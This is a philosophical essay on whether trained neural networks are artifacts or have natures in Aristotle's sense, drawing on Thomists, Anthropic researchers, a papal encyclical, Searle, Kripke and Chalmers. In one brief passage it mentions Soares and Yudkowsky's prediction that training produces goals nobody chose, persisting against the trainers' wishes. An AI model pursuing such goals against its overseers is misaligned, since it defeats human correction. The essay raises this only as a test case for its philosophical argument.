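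Tabaczek considers the objection that machine learning might give a program rudimentary ends of its own. A spelling corrector, for example, might begin to recognize words missing from its dictionary, and this new disposition could perhaps count as such an end. He replies that these dispositions derive from ends the engineers introduced, and that an aggregate's goal-directedness can only be accidental.

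The first half of this reply is not enough, because a sheepdog's herding also derives partly from what breeders wanted, yet on Feser's account of dog breeds the tendency belongs to the dog. The second half would settle the question, but it assumes that a network is an aggregate, which the third and fourth premises are meant to establish. The word "teleonomy" does not help, because Mayr used it for organisms as well. Tabaczek quotes Mayr's remark that an animal acting on its genetic code is neither more nor less purposive than a programmed computer. The example is also an easy case for the reply, because in it the program's constructor foresaw and planned for the new disposition.

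Tabaczek's paper shows that a Thomist can accept that networks learn. He finds it plausible that artifacts could develop stable new dispositions through repeated action. A medical system that made sound judgements about treatment might have what he calls "machine" prudence, but it would not have the human virtue.

Onyeukaziri applies Aristotle's definition of nature directly to AI. He argues that all AI systems compute, but so do many machines that nobody calls intelligent. He infers that AI "has no essence, it only has a structure". This does not follow, because animals share growth with plants and still have natures of their own.

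Onyeukaziri has a better argument, based on the role of information processing in living things. He argues that information processing changes an animal's whole being and is part of a life that begins with birth and ends in death. A machine processes information to solve problems for people, as an extension of what living things do, and this has nothing to do with the machine's life or death. If he is right, a network is not alive. But that doesn't show that it is an artifact, because Aristotle counts earth and water as natural even though they are not alive either.

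Other Thomists and Aristotelians argue from the limits of machine thinking. *The Ontology of AI* (Crespo 2024) treats AI as an artifact and concludes that it can perform some intellectual activities but cannot grasp essences and causes. Feser says that machine learning, like earlier AI, is designed to simulate intelligence. He compares its designers to stage magicians, whose sleight of hand is not the sort of method that could produce real magic, however convincing the trick. His longer critique of AI is in *Immortal Souls*, his defence of the Thomist account of human nature.

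The designers' aim cannot show that a trained network is an artifact, since a breeder who wanted only an ornament would still get a real dog. The argument has to depend on the method instead. Feser says that algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning, which is part of his wider view of computation. Even if he is right, it would follow that a network does not understand, but that would not make it an artifact, since corn does not understand anything either and is still a natural substance.

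### Which premises the "grown" view denies

A defender of the "grown" view can accept the first premise and deny the second. They can argue that engineers use the optimizer but do not put their art into the network through it, because they have to examine the finished network to learn how it works. That alone would not make the network natural. If the engineers' art did not extend to the network's organization, and the network's parts had no tendency towards that organization, the network would be like the vines that fell into the shape of a hammock.

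The defender must therefore also deny the third premise, and the best way is to argue that it is about the wrong material. Matter is relative for Aristotle, so the immediate material of a trained network may be an untrained network, with silicon as a more distant material. During training, the network does move towards lower error, and often towards particular methods of reaching it. The Thomist will answer that people built this tendency into the training procedure, as a clockmaker builds a clock so that its hands go round. To resist that answer, the defender has to find a tendency towards the trained form in the network itself, like the tendency towards corn that Feser says teosinte already had.

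## The case that a trained network is grown and not made

Most people who say that networks are grown mean that the companies that train language models cannot explain in detail how the models work. This is a point about engineering, and most of the people making it have not looked for a tendency of this kind. The comparison has since appeared in a papal encyclical, and at least one writer on Aristotle has argued, on other grounds, that AI systems share some features of natural substances.

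### From a podcast to an encyclical

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team that studies the inside of its models, said of neural networks in late 2024 that "we grow them" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He compared the architecture to a scaffold on which circuits grow, and the training objective to a light that they grow towards. (A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the network's work.) He called the result an "almost biological entity or organism" and, moments later, an "artifact". He also said both that developers created it and that they didn't, so his choice of words in conversation is weak evidence for either view.

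In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with the remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Similarly, developers set the conditions for training, and the model's mechanisms emerge from them. Amodei adds that people understand many other systems in principle but not in detail, such as snowflakes, economies and the development of the human brain. An economy is not an organism, so comparing networks to these systems doesn't commit him to the view that a network resembles an organism.

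Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. They titled the second chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think AI researchers originally hoped to discover the principles of intelligence, much as aeronautical engineers study which shapes make good wings. When progress was slow, researchers turned to training, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book called *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that they also compare AI researchers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect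 its behaviour.

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky respond to experts who say that scientists must understand AI because they built it. They reply that engineers write readable code, but that this code is "the framework used to grow the AI" and not the AI itself. In their view, the experts know a lot about the growing process and very little about what it produces. They describe the product as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer". The word "stumbled" suggests luck, although the optimizer calculates its steps.

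In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI signed on 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not directly design every detail but create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". The word "framework" is as close to Olah's scaffold as it is to Soares and Yudkowsky's language, so we can't tell from it where the Vatican found the idea.

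In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, delivered at the encyclical's presentation, Olah (2026) says that people understand an airplane because they designed every part of it and know the physics that acts on it. AI models, by contrast, grow on a structure that roughly follows the brain's, and on "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech". He agrees with the pope that they remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them, and he asks the Church for discernment about "the nature of AI models". His team has found structures in them that mirror results from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that function in some ways like joy, fear and grief, but he says he doesn't know what that means.

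### Three claims in one word

Calling a network grown can mean that its makers do not understand it, that they did not specify it, or that it has a nature of its own. None of these claims implies the others.

A lack of understanding is a fact about people, and it can end without any change in the network. When Nanda and colleagues worked out how their addition network added, its weights did not change. Amodei bets that within five to ten years researchers will be able to examine even very advanced models and reliably diagnose their problems. If he is right, a model that puzzles its makers today could become fairly well understood, but if the model has a nature, it could hardly lose that nature by being understood.

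A lack of specification is a fact about the network's origin, and it is a matter of degree. Kraus points out that no engineer oversaw biological evolution, whereas people can pause an AI system's training, test the system and make changes. At the Vatican, Olah spoke of "what character we choose" for a model, which suggests that developers decide quite a lot about its behavior, even if they decide little about its mechanism.

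Amodei, Olah, Soares and Yudkowsky, and the pope all hold that people do not fully understand current systems and did not specify them in detail. None of them claims that a network has a nature of its own in Aristotle's sense, which would be a claim about what the finished network is. Olah comes near it when he speaks of an organism, but he qualifies this with "almost", and at the Vatican he leaves the question of what the models are to others.

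In *Resources for Chapter 2*, Soares and Yudkowsky deny that AI is "just another machine", although they accept that it is code running on computers. They also expect training to produce goals that nobody chose. But as Kraus explains, they use "want" in a thin sense, in which the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings. People wrote the procedure Stockfish uses to search for moves, so a thing can want something in this sense without having grown.

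The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also says that calling AI "just math" is like calling human beings "just biochemistry". A Thomist would agree that human beings are more than biochemistry, but only because they have a substantial form. The comparison supports the "grown" view only if a network has something similar, which the view's defenders need to prove.

### Can something cultivated be only an imitation?

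In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, immediately after describing AI systems as cultivated, Leo writes that they merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence. The two paragraphs can seem to conflict, because we don't usually think of a cultivated thing as an imitation; a cultivated rose, unlike a silk one, is a real rose.

They are consistent if "cultivated" describes only how the systems come to be, and Leo's explanation of the word supports this reading. He calls the systems cultivated because of what developers leave undesigned, not because of what they do afterwards. Paragraph 99 is about how their abilities compare with ours, and a process that nobody fully designed can produce an imitation as easily as the real thing.

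Even the claim that a network has a nature would not contradict paragraph 99. A parrot imitates human speech without the understanding that speech normally expresses, yet it is still a natural substance with a life of its own. So a Thomist cannot prove that networks are artifacts by citing paragraph 99, any more than a defender of the "grown" view can prove that they have natures by citing paragraph 98.

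Leo concludes in paragraph 99 that the systems merely imitate, though he admits in paragraph 98 that even their developers don't know what is going on inside them. His confidence could come from a doctrine about human intelligence, for example that understanding requires a power that no arrangement of matter can supply. Someone who accepts such a doctrine doesn't need to know how the network works to agree with him. Without it, the developers' ignorance is a reason to hold his conclusion less firmly.

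### Cooper's argument from autonomy

*Examining Aristotle's Substance* (2025), Braden Cooper's paper in the undergraduate philosophy journal *Stance*, brings AI systems close to natural substances. Cooper bases his argument on what the systems can do, not on how engineers train them. He defines autonomy as the level at which something might count as an independent agent. On the traditional view, he says, artifacts differ from living organisms because they depend on something else to act. A wind-up toy contains a source of motion, but someone else put it there, so the motion is accidental to the toy.

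Some AI agents, however, can now perform tasks with very little human input. Cooper also cites xenobots, tiny robots that researchers made from frog cells and that can reproduce. He concludes that such systems have properties that people normally ascribe to natural substances, including self-direction and self-replication. In his view, a fully autonomous AI system would also meet the definition of a substance in the *Categories*, because it would be a separate individual that did not rely on anything else to operate. But he concedes that AI systems do not come to be by nature, so he proposes a spectrum between artifacts and natural substances, on which a system could move in either direction as it develops.

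Xenobots don't help with the case of neural networks, because they are made of living frog cells and a network contains no living material. The cells do the moving, so Aristotle could treat xenobots much as he treats the planted bed, and say that whatever is alive in them belongs to the frog tissue and not to the shape that researchers gave it.

The AI agents are more relevant, but Cooper's reason for excluding the toy seems to exclude them too. If the toy's motion is accidental because somebody else put it there, so is the agent's, because engineers gave the agent its ability to act. The agent runs for longer and copes with more situations, but a toy with a stronger spring would also run for longer, and its motion would still be accidental.

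Cooper discusses an objection that the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the "finality argument". According to this argument, an AI system cannot be fully autonomous because it would have no basis for changing the final goal its creator gave it, and so would never change it. Cooper replies that the autonomy of AI systems will go on improving, and that free will in a machine is not impossible. He could answer more simply that an olive tree cannot change its final goal either, yet is still a natural thing. For Aristotle, a natural thing's goal must be its own, but the thing need not be able to change it.

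### What training adds to the argument

Training makes the agent different from the wind-up toy. The toy's maker knew about the spring and put it there to make the toy move. Nobody put the rotation method into the addition network in that way. This difference allows a stronger argument than Cooper's.

When a network does something as a network, such as answering a question, the source of the behaviour seems to be the network's own organization, which took shape during training and now governs what it does. The silicon does not seem to be the source, because the same chips could run a payroll just as readily. Nor does a design in an engineer's mind, because no engineer had this organization in mind. Chance also seems unlikely, since Aristotle says that chance results do not happen always or for the most part, and separate networks often develop the same parts. The organization belongs to the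 network because of what the network is, and a thing with such a source of change has a nature in Aristotle's sense.

Most of the evidence that different networks develop the same parts comes from research on vision models. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Olah says that every vision model contains units that detect curves, and that researchers have found curve detectors in monkeys too. Researchers found another kind of detector, which responds where fine detail meets coarse detail, in artificial networks before they found it in rodents. If networks and animals develop the same parts without anyone intending it, networks may tend towards a certain form, as teosinte tended towards corn.

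Olah explains the convergence differently, in what he calls "wild speculation". He suggests that the world contains lines and dogs, and the simplest way to make sense of pictures of it is to have the ideas of a line and a dog, so different systems end up with them. If so, the regularity comes from what the pictures show, or from which pictures people take. Olah's own example is that every network his team examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. The networks had been shown a great many photographs of him, so the shared neuron doesn't imply that networks tend by nature to develop one.

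A defender can reply that an olive tree also needs soil and light, and that these affect its shape without depriving it of a nature. But an olive stone and a grain of wheat grow into different plants in the same soil because the seeds differ. With networks, the difference often comes from the training data. The same untrained network can learn to continue English or French, depending on the text it receives. Its architecture limits what it can become, but within those limits the data and the error measure determine much of the result, as a seed does for a plant.

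### Why an unusual origin is not enough

The main reply to the "grown" view is that an unusual origin does not by itself give a thing an inner principle of change. Ruling out the silicon, the engineer's design and chance does not show that the source is in the network, because some things have no inner source. A swallow's nest has none, even though swallows build their nests in much the same way every time. A network's history might show that it lacks an exemplar, which is one mark of an artifact, but this would not show that it has a nature.

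The same reply answers the common objection that a network can't have a nature because people set up its training. If origin doesn't settle what a thing is, Cooper concedes more than he needs to when he treats the fact that AI systems do not arise by nature as a reason to keep them apart from natural substances.

The defender must also identify behaviour in the finished network that comes from the network as a whole and not just from its materials, the optimizer or the person who types the question. Growth during training is not enough, because the weights no longer change in ordinary use.

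The case also requires an end that belongs to the network, so that some results would be good or bad for it regardless of what anyone wanted. Low error is not such an end, because engineers chose the measure. A goal that persisted against the trainers' wishes, of the kind that Soares and Yudkowsky predict, would be better evidence but still not enough. A thermostat with a faulty sensor keeps a room at a temperature that nobody chose, and turns the heat back up whenever someone opens a window, but that temperature is not good for the thermostat.

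## The argument that computation exists only for an observer

Thomists and defenders of the "grown" view disagree about what a trained network is, but both assume that the machine in the data centre really contains one. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that a physical process counts as computation only because someone treats it as one. If he is right, it makes no difference how engineers arrived at the weights, because hand-typed and trained weights would depend on an interpreter in the same way.

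### From symbols to observers

Searle gave the argument in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association and reworked it in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His target was the theory that the brain is a digital computer, not AI. Ten years earlier, in his Chinese Room argument, he had described a man in a room who follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding Chinese. This was meant to show that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. Feser argues in the same way when he claims that algorithms never respond to the meaning of symbols, a claim he still applied to machine learning in 2026. In these arguments, both philosophers grant that there are symbols in the machine, but Searle no longer granted this in 1990.

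His reasoning goes as follows.

1. On the standard definition, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computer manipulates symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
2. Nobody who opens a computer finds 0s and 1s inside. They find physical states, such as voltages, that people treat as 0s and 1s.
3. Almost any physical state could serve. The philosopher Ned Block describes one switch that uses 4 volts and 7 volts for the two digits, and another that works by means of cats, mice and cheese.
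4. Being a symbol is therefore not a physical property like mass. A state is a symbol only relative to someone who uses it as one.
5. Computation, which consists in manipulating symbols, is therefore also relative to such a person. Nobody could discover that an object is a computer in itself.

One might object that a carburettor can be brass or steel and still be a physical kind of thing. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which is why nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. But the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn has remarked that trained pigeons could carry out a computation. Searle thinks this is possible because computation requires only that someone can assign 0s and 1s to what the birds do.

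Searle's best-known example is the wall behind him. So many molecules are moving in it that some pattern in their movements must match the formal structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Under the right description, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program. But Searle's argument doesn't depend on the wall. He expects that a stricter definition, requiring causal connections between a program's states, would exclude it. As Preston notes, he considers the point about symbols more fundamental. He compares computers with chairs. Explorers might find rocks in the shape of a chair, but a rock functions as a chair only for people who use it or regard it as one. An Aristotelian need not accept the comparison, since Papandreou counts a stone that fell into the shape of a seat as a seat.

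Searle also denies that programs cause anything. In his view, electrical states cause other electrical states, and "program" is our name for a pattern in them. We do explain a machine's response to a key by saying which text editor it was running. Searle takes this explanation to be about what the programmers intended, like saying that a book opens with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*.

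That account fits a trained network badly. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on five frequencies that no programmer intended it to use. An explanation that mentions these frequencies must refer to something in the machine. Searle could answer that the explanation refers to a pattern of physical events, which he agrees people can discover, and that only the word "calculation" comes from us.

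### One circuit, two labels

Suppose a circuit uses Block's two voltages, 4 and 7 volts. It has two inputs and one output, and the output is at 7 volts only when both inputs are.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If 7 volts means 1 | If 4 volts means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 4 volts | 7 volts | 4 volts | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 7 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
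| 7 volts | 7 volts | 7 volts | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

An engineer who reads 7 volts as 1 has an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. A colleague who reads 4 volts as 1 in the same circuit has an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. They agree about every voltage, and no measurement could show that either is wrong.

People choose the labels, but the circuit limits which functions they can read into it. An exclusive-or gate gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match, so it divides the four cases into two and two. This circuit divides them into three and one. Swapping the labels, even separately on each wire, can change which case is the odd one out but not the three-to-one division, so no labelling of these voltages makes the circuit an exclusive-or gate.

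### Kripke on what a machine is supposed to do

Even after people agree on the labels, it may be unclear which function a machine computes. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem in a footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in lectures two years later. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains it from a transcript of one of those lectures. Consider a calculator that multiplies. "Nultiplication" is an operation that gives the ordinary product when the numbers are smaller than some enormous number N, and zero otherwise. If nobody will ever enter a number as large as N, the two operations agree on every problem the calculator will be given, so nobody can tell from its answers which one it performs.

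A machine breaks down when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not determine what that is. Burgess calls this the most crucial point in Kripke's discussion. It means that we cannot show that a calculator multiplies just by saying that it would go on giving products if it never ran out of memory or broke down. A calculator that returns zero for huge numbers is faulty if it is supposed to multiply, but works correctly if it is supposed to nultiply. For an ordinary calculator, we can settle which it is supposed to do by appealing to the designers' intentions, but we could not do this for one that had simply fallen from the sky.

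Stabler (1987) replies in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of computing a function can meet the criticism without circularity. *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, a critic's web page, argues more simply that different methods need different wiring, so anyone who traced the wiring could tell which operation the machine performs. Tracing the wiring would reveal whether a calculator has a special part for comparing its inputs with N. But if a calculator has no such part and merely fails at large numbers, the wiring does not show whether the failure is a fault.

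Kripke's point about faults holds even without enormous numbers. The addition network has 12,769 possible inputs (113 × 113), so a researcher could check them all. Suppose it gets one wrong when judged by addition with remainders. We could also define a function that matches every answer the network gives, and by that function it makes no errors. The weights fit both descriptions. We call the answer an error because Nanda and colleagues wanted the network to add with remainders. To that extent, Kripke's argument supports the Thomist premise that a network's end comes from its makers or users.

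### How much structure a computation needs

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) is the most detailed reply to the example of the wall. It mainly answers the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had tried to prove a similar claim. Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. If we label its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does.

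Chalmers objects that these labels only record what the rock happened to do. An object implements a machine only if it *would* go from A to B whenever it was in A, however it got there and even if its surroundings were slightly different. It must also have states that match those the machine could enter but doesn't on this occasion.

He then shows that these conditions are still too weak, because any object that contains a clock and a dial can satisfy them for every machine that takes no input. He therefore adds requirements about inputs and, more importantly, about parts. A real computer's state has many components in different places, and what each does next depends on the others. To run the program, an object needs parts that depend on one another in the corresponding way, for every possible combination of their states and not just those that actually occur. The molecules of a wall almost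 certainly don't depend on one another in this way.

An object could still, in principle, meet Chalmers's definition of running a program by keeping a record of its entire history in each of its parts, but an object with three parts would then grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps. Chalmers admits this, though he thinks such an object would not really be running the program.

These replies answer the wall example for practical purposes, but Searle had already been willing to drop it. The two-label circuit is harder to answer. Chalmers grants that most objects implement several computations and that an observer may choose which of them to describe, but he denies that this choice affects what the object implements. He would say that the circuit implements both AND and OR. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to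 implement different complex machines at once, so the ambiguity may not be confined to small circuits.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given machine executing a program. This could matter to someone who thinks a sequence of states is enough for a mind, but it matters less to an Aristotelian, because a thing's nature includes what it would do in circumstances that never arise. For example, an olive stone kept in a jar could sprout if someone planted it.

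The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini requires a computer to have a purpose as well as a causal structure. On his mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states by a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on the material that carries them. Rocks and walls have no such function, so they don't compute. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, reports that many philosophers have settled on the mechanistic account, although he thinks that a system must also have semantic properties to compute, as laptops and nervous systems do. Piccinini doesn't require semantic properties, so he can say that the two-label circuit has the function of producing 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and that "AND" and "OR" are names we add.

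Piccinini derives functions from the goals of organisms. An organ's function depends on what it contributes to the animal's survival and reproduction, and a device's function depends on the goals of the people who make or use it. On this view, the calculations in a data centre are real and continue when nobody is watching, but they still serve someone's goals. A Thomist could accept this account of data centres. Burgess would reject Piccinini's account of organs, since he thinks natural selection gives the heart an activity but no purpose.

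### Feser's return to Aristotle

Feser (2016), in *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again*, argues that Searle's objection is unanswerable for anyone who accepts the "mechanical" picture of nature, as he thinks most of Searle's critics do. Galileo and Descartes proposed this picture and tried to keep Aristotle's forms and ends out of it. But Feser also thinks that computational descriptions in biology and physics pick out what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns". If both claims are right, the mechanical picture must be wrong. He concludes that scientists who describe nature in terms of programs and information are bringing back Aristotle's formal and final causes under new names.

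Aristotelian ends would solve Kripke's problem for natural things. For Aristotle, an olive seedling's end is to become an olive tree, so a seedling that withers in good soil has failed, whatever anybody intended. If a process in the seedling carried out a program for growth, there would be a fact about when the process had gone wrong, even without an observer.

The web page *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."* quotes and disputes some of Feser's supporting points, such as his claim that an algorithm is goal-oriented because it must have an outcome. The page replies that every logic gate is already goal-oriented, since it leads from several inputs to fewer outputs, so Aristotle isn't needed to explain it. But a funnel also leads from wide to narrow, and it would be odd to say it has a goal apart from what people use it for.

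Feser (2017), in *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, argues that anyone who thinks the brain, the genome or the universe is a kind of computer is an Aristotelian, whether they realize it or not. A better way for a scientist to resist this conclusion is to treat the computer as a metaphor, as one reader suggested in the comments. In that case, Feser has shown only that people who take the comparison literally need to account for natural ends.

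Feser's position does little to support the "grown" view. On his account, computation could be real in a seedling because the seedling has an end of its own. But he classes computers with Tarzan's hammock, whose end comes from Tarzan, so a defender of the "grown" view would still have to show that the network has an end of its own.

### Does the argument apply to brains?

If computation depends on an observer, brains do not compute in themselves either. This was Searle's main conclusion. He says that the brain does no information processing, and that seeing a car come towards you is a concrete biological event, like digesting a meal. No observer has to interpret your neurons for you to see the car. He was more cautious in The New York Review of Books, where he said that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers, but did not say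 that nobody could.

Kripke's problem is more troublesome. If a calculator's physical states do not determine whether it multiplies or nultiplies, a brain's may not either. Burgess says that without a designer who has told us his intentions, the brain is "a piece of meat" that people can regard as running various programs. Yet the argument about machines needs an interpreter whose own thoughts are definite, because otherwise nobody could assign a program to anything. Searle holds that someone who consciously works through a long division really is following its rules, but he does not explain how the chemistry of the brain determines which rules those are.

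Some Thomists welcome the difficulty. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, defends James Ross's argument that formal thinking is not a physical process. Ross argues that all formal thinking, such as adding, is determinate, meaning that it is definitely one operation and not another, while no physical process is determinate. On this view, the interpreter's thoughts are determinate because the intellect is not material. But someone who is confident that brains do all our thinking will conclude that one of the argument's premises is false.

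Whichever answer is right, a brain that people could interpret in several ways would still be an organ of a living animal, not an artifact.

### Interpreting a thing and making it

Feser writes that if Searle is right, computation is "a kind of human artifact". This does not follow in the Aristotelian sense of "artifact". A carpenter makes a bed by changing the wood, and the bed keeps its arrangement when no one is there to interpret it. Interpreting something does not change it. The figure of Orion, for example, exists only for people who group certain stars together, but those stars were not arranged by art.

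The same difference appears in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, where Feser (2023) compares substances, artifacts and aggregates with Searle's three kinds of intentionality (the property of being about something). A thought has intentionality intrinsically, a written sentence derives it from the people who use it, and water running downhill merely behaves as if it wanted to reach the sea. By this comparison, a program that engineers install on a computer belongs with the sentence, and the WordStar in Searle's wall belongs with the water. Both programs depend on people, but only the installed one is a product of their art.

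Having a maker does not make a thing's purpose depend on an observer, either. Gaine's *God is an Artificer*, a reply to Feser's article, points out that Aquinas calls all natural things "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself". Aquinas believed that God gives them substantial forms and ends of their own, which a carpenter cannot give a bed.

Theologians have also asked what is left to discuss if computation has only the significance people attribute to it. Wales (2022), in *Metaphysics, Meaning, and Morality*, answers by drawing on Augustine, who saw interpretation as a moral act closely connected to love. On that view, how people train and use a network matters even if its meaning depends on them.

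How people train a neural network also matters to what it is. Training leaves a pattern of electrical charges in a computer's memory. Those charges may count as weights, and the resulting voltages as words, only if someone interprets them that way, but the pattern exists without an interpreter. Erasing it would change how the machine behaves, whatever anyone took the charges to mean. Searle's argument leaves open whether the pattern is an accidental form that people imposed on the silicon or, as a defender of the "grown" view would have to show, an inner source of change.

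## Does a network have its own source of change?

The pattern of charges that training leaves in a computer's memory helps determine what the machine does next, but being inside the machine is not enough to make it a nature. On Aristotle's definition, a nature must also belong to a thing directly and because of what the thing is. He discusses several awkward cases that show how strict this requirement is.

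### The doctor, the puppets and the stone

Aristotle denies that a doctor's recovery has an inner source when he cures himself, even though the skill that cures him is his own. The man can be cured because he is ill, and he has the skill because he studied medicine, but it is a coincidence that both are true of him. In *The Principles of Natural Science*, the second book of his *Commentary on the Physics*, Aquinas adds that the same is true of all artificial things.

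Stavrianeas, in *Nature as a Principle of Change*, contrasts the doctor who treats himself with the bed that falls because it is wooden. The doctor's skill belongs to the patient only by coincidence. The bed's tendency to fall is less of a coincidence, since a bed has to be made of something, but it belongs to the wood first and to the bed only through the wood. Similarly, the angles of an isosceles triangle necessarily add up to two right angles, but because it is a triangle, not because two of its sides are equal. We can therefore ask whether a source of change belongs to a network only by coincidence, and whether it belongs to the network only through the chips.

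In *On the Generation of Animals*, Aristotle uses the automatic puppets of his day to explain how a father can shape an embryo that he is no longer touching. The puppet's parts have a capacity for movement while they are at rest. Once someone sets the first part moving, it moves the next, and the rest follow without another touch. An embryo is natural, so Aristotle cannot think that being set in motion from outside makes something an artifact. For him the difference is that a smith's art stays in the smith, whereas the movement of nature is in the offspring itself and comes from a parent that already has the form.

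The embryo also soon takes over its own development. Later in *On the Generation of Animals*, Aristotle compares it to a son who has set up house away from his father. The heart forms first and orders the rest of the body. He says that animals made of wood or stone have no principle of growth.

A falling stone has a nature but does not move itself. Aristotle argues in the *Physics* that only living things move themselves, and that anything able to start itself could also stop itself, which a stone cannot do. A stone is also continuous throughout, so it has no separate part that could move the rest. It falls because of whatever made it heavy or, in a lesser sense, because of whoever removed an obstacle, as when someone pulls away a supporting pillar. The fall is still natural, because the stone contains a source of motion, "not of moving something or of causing motion, but of suffering it".

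Aquinas extends this to water over a fire, where the fire seems to be the whole cause of the change. Some thinkers had supposed that matter contains an incomplete form, which helps the outside cause. Aquinas replies that such a form cannot act, because a thing acts only insofar as it actually exists. He thinks changes like the water's are natural because the matter has a natural capacity for the form it receives. Wood can receive the form of a bed, but it has no natural capacity for that form, so carpentry is not a natural process.

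A nature can therefore be passive. Needing a user's input does not by itself rule out a network's having a nature, and Cooper sets the standard too high by requiring full autonomy. Waterlow (1978), in *Nature, Change and Agency in Aristotle's Physics*, points out that for Aristotle no change is entirely independent of outside conditions. On her reading, a natural substance itself determines what some of its changes will be, and those changes follow a single pattern that reflects the substance's unity.

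### Can training do what a shipbuilder cannot?

Some people argued that nature does not act for the sake of anything, because it does not deliberate. Aristotle answers that art does not deliberate either. In Aquinas's examples, a practised writer does not wonder how to form each letter, and a harpist who stopped to think about every chord would seem a beginner. Aristotle says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, wood would produce ships by nature. Aquinas concludes that nature is a divine art "impressed upon things", as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to move themselves into the form of a ship.

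Aquinas chose the example because no shipbuilder can do this. Gaine explains that, for Aquinas, human craftsmen need existing material, whereas God gives a thing its whole being. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* finds two principles behind the remark. Natural things work towards definite ends through something in them, and things without knowledge need something outside them to direct them towards one. Aquinas reconciles the two by holding that God directs natural things through the inner principles he gives them.

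A network's weights do not change themselves during training. A separate program, the optimizer, makes every change. If an engineer switches the optimizer off, the weights stay as they are, and the engineer can use the same optimizer on a different network. Nobody organizes the weights by hand, but training is like an automated shipyard, in which machines cut and fit the timbers while the shipbuilder is at home.

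Each change depends on the network's present state, but the program makes the change. In the example with a single weight, the program raised the weight because its value of 0.5 made the output too low. Similarly, the grain of a plank affects which way a carpenter planes it, but the carpenter does the planing.

Aquinas holds that nothing can alter itself unless one part of it acts and another part is changed. Waterlow finds the same structure in Aristotle's account of animals, where the soul seems to be the part that acts and the body the part that changes. Someone could try to save the comparison with the timbers by treating the optimizer and the network as two such parts of one thing, but they can be separated as easily as a doctor and a patient. When training ends, the company keeps the network and has no further use for the optimizer, whereas an olive tree cannot lose its power of growth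 and remain an olive tree.

Aquinas also says that a natural process runs from a definite starting point to a definite end unless something prevents it. An untrained network has no such end of its own, because what it becomes depends so much on the training data. So training does not do what Aquinas's shipbuilder would have to do. The trained network might still have its own source of change.

### A model with frozen weights

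In ordinary use, a language model's weights do not change while it answers. This does not rule out its having a nature. Aristotle distinguishes someone who is still learning a science from someone who has learned it but is thinking about something else. The second person can use the knowledge without learning anything more, and will use it if nothing prevents it. An untrained network is like the learner, and a trained one is more like the person who already knows.

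The comparison fails for weights in storage. According to Stavrianeas, a natural capacity remains inactive only because of something outside it. Air trapped under water, for example, rises as soon as the obstacle is gone. Removing obstacles does not activate a file of weights, because a program has to read the file and carry out the multiplications. An olive stone in a jar also needs water and soil, but once it has them, the stone itself does the sprouting, whereas the program does the calculating for a file of weights.

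Perhaps the question should be asked about the whole running machine, including its chips, program and weights. This machine resembles a music box, in which a spring supplies the movement, a person winds it, and the pins on a cylinder determine the tune. In the data centre, the power supply and chips produce the electrical changes, the user's prompt starts them, and the weights determine which answer comes out. Determining the answer is a real contribution that belongs to the network as such, and an animal's form similarly directs heat and movement that the animal shares with lifeless things. But the pins of a music box also direct the spring's movement without being a nature, so directing change is not enough to make the weights a nature.

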